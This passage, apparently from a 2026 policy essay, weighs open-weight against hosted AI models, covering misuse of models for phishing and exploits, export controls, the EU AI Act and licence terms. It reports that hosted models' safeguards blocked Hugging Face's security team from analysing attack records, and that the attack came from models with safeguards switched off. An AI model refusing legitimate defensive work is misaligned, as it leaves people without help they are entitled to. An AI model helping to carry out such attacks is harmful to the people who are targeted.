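| Writing a phishing email | 0.95 | 4% |
| Writing an exploit that only the newest hosted model can write | 0.10 | 72% |
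| The same exploit, after the release of a comparable open model | 0.80 | 16% |

Almost any model can write a convincing phishing email, and so can many people. Even a perfect filter on a hosted model would prevent only 5% of the harm from these emails, and it would inconvenience honest users who write about fraud. Help with a difficult exploit deserves strict control while the hosted model is new. If open-weight models are six months behind, the control loses most of its value once they catch up.

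Some critics think that *s* was already high for hacking before GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could find many of the flaws Mythos finds without using such a model. That applies to skilled researchers, but a criminal who could not have written the exploit alone gains much more from the model. The 2024 judgment about software flaws is probably out of date for models that also write the exploit.

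A developer that applies the test also has to choose which model to compare its own with. Moonshot said it filtered K3.1 Pro so that it would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own count it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking benchmark and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. But K3.1 Pro scored far higher than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only three months before.

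### The case for open weights

Open weights protect users from the provider's decisions as well as its mistakes. AISI, which also warns about the risks, notes that users can keep their data on their own computers and adapt the model to a particular task, and that no provider can change or withdraw it. Some of AISI's safety research depends on having the weights.

Competition is another benefit. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter signed by more than 50 companies. According to the Center for AI Safety, it argued that open models give businesses more access to AI, support economic growth and make providers compete. The letter envisaged cheap, specialised open models for most work and the most capable models for problems that need them, and it did not ask developers to publish everything.

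The signatories had an interest in the outcome. Several used Chinese open models, which the White House was reportedly considering banning, and Nvidia sells chips for running models. Competition is still a real benefit, as the history of United Shoe suggests. The harder problem is that a model is the most capable for only a few months, so a policy of publishing everything below the frontier would soon include the models that hosts restrict today.

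Hugging Face's experience after its break-in is the best practical argument for having an open model ready. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the company's security team tried to analyse records of the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the records because they contained malicious commands. The team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The providers could not tell that the team was investigating an attack rather than carrying one out. The attack itself had come from models whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for a test.

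OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for controlled data sharing, thinks a host could make an exception if the customer could prove who it was and where the records came from. The trusted-access programmes that hosts now offer to security professionals could also help. But a company has to join before an attack, because its team has no time to apply during one, whereas a downloaded model is available immediately.

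People disagree about whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on speed, since the attacks worked before the repairs reached users. But a software maker can shorten that delay, and Firefox and Chrome now get updates every week.

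### Policies that change the supply of substitutes

Governments can affect *s* by making good open models harder to train or publish. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

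Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each model were as good as before. Suppose an open model is five months behind hosted models when it comes out, and hosted models keep improving at a steady rate. If the next open model arrives six months later, the lag reaches 11 months by then and averages eight. If it arrives a year later, the lag reaches 17 months and averages 11. Other developers' releases would fill part of the gap, but most of the leading developers are Chinese and the rule affects them too.

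China may itself restrict AI exports. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft also does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or programming interface. It would therefore not restrict today's open models. If officials later restricted new ones, Chinese developers would have a reason to offer them to foreigners only as hosted services, as American developers do.

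The United States has mostly encouraged open models. A government report in 2024 recommended against restricting them, and the administration's 2025 plan treats them as strategically valuable. The ban on Chinese models that officials were considering in July would reduce *s* very little, since criminals and foreigners could keep using copies. It would mainly affect law-abiding American companies. OpenMined also cites reports that government pressure on hosted models is leading some developers to publish their weights, because officials then cannot order anyone to switch the model off. A government that overuses its power over hosts may therefore increase the supply of models it cannot control.

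The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of both open and hosted-only models. It exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those it classes as a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in that class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of systemic-risk models or demand corrections, though the developer of an open model can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

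Developers can also set limits in the licence. Tunguz reports that any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the full GLM-5.3. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition. The review gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which have the staff to monitor their customers and a reputation to protect. Smaller hosts and people who run the model themselves do not need the review.
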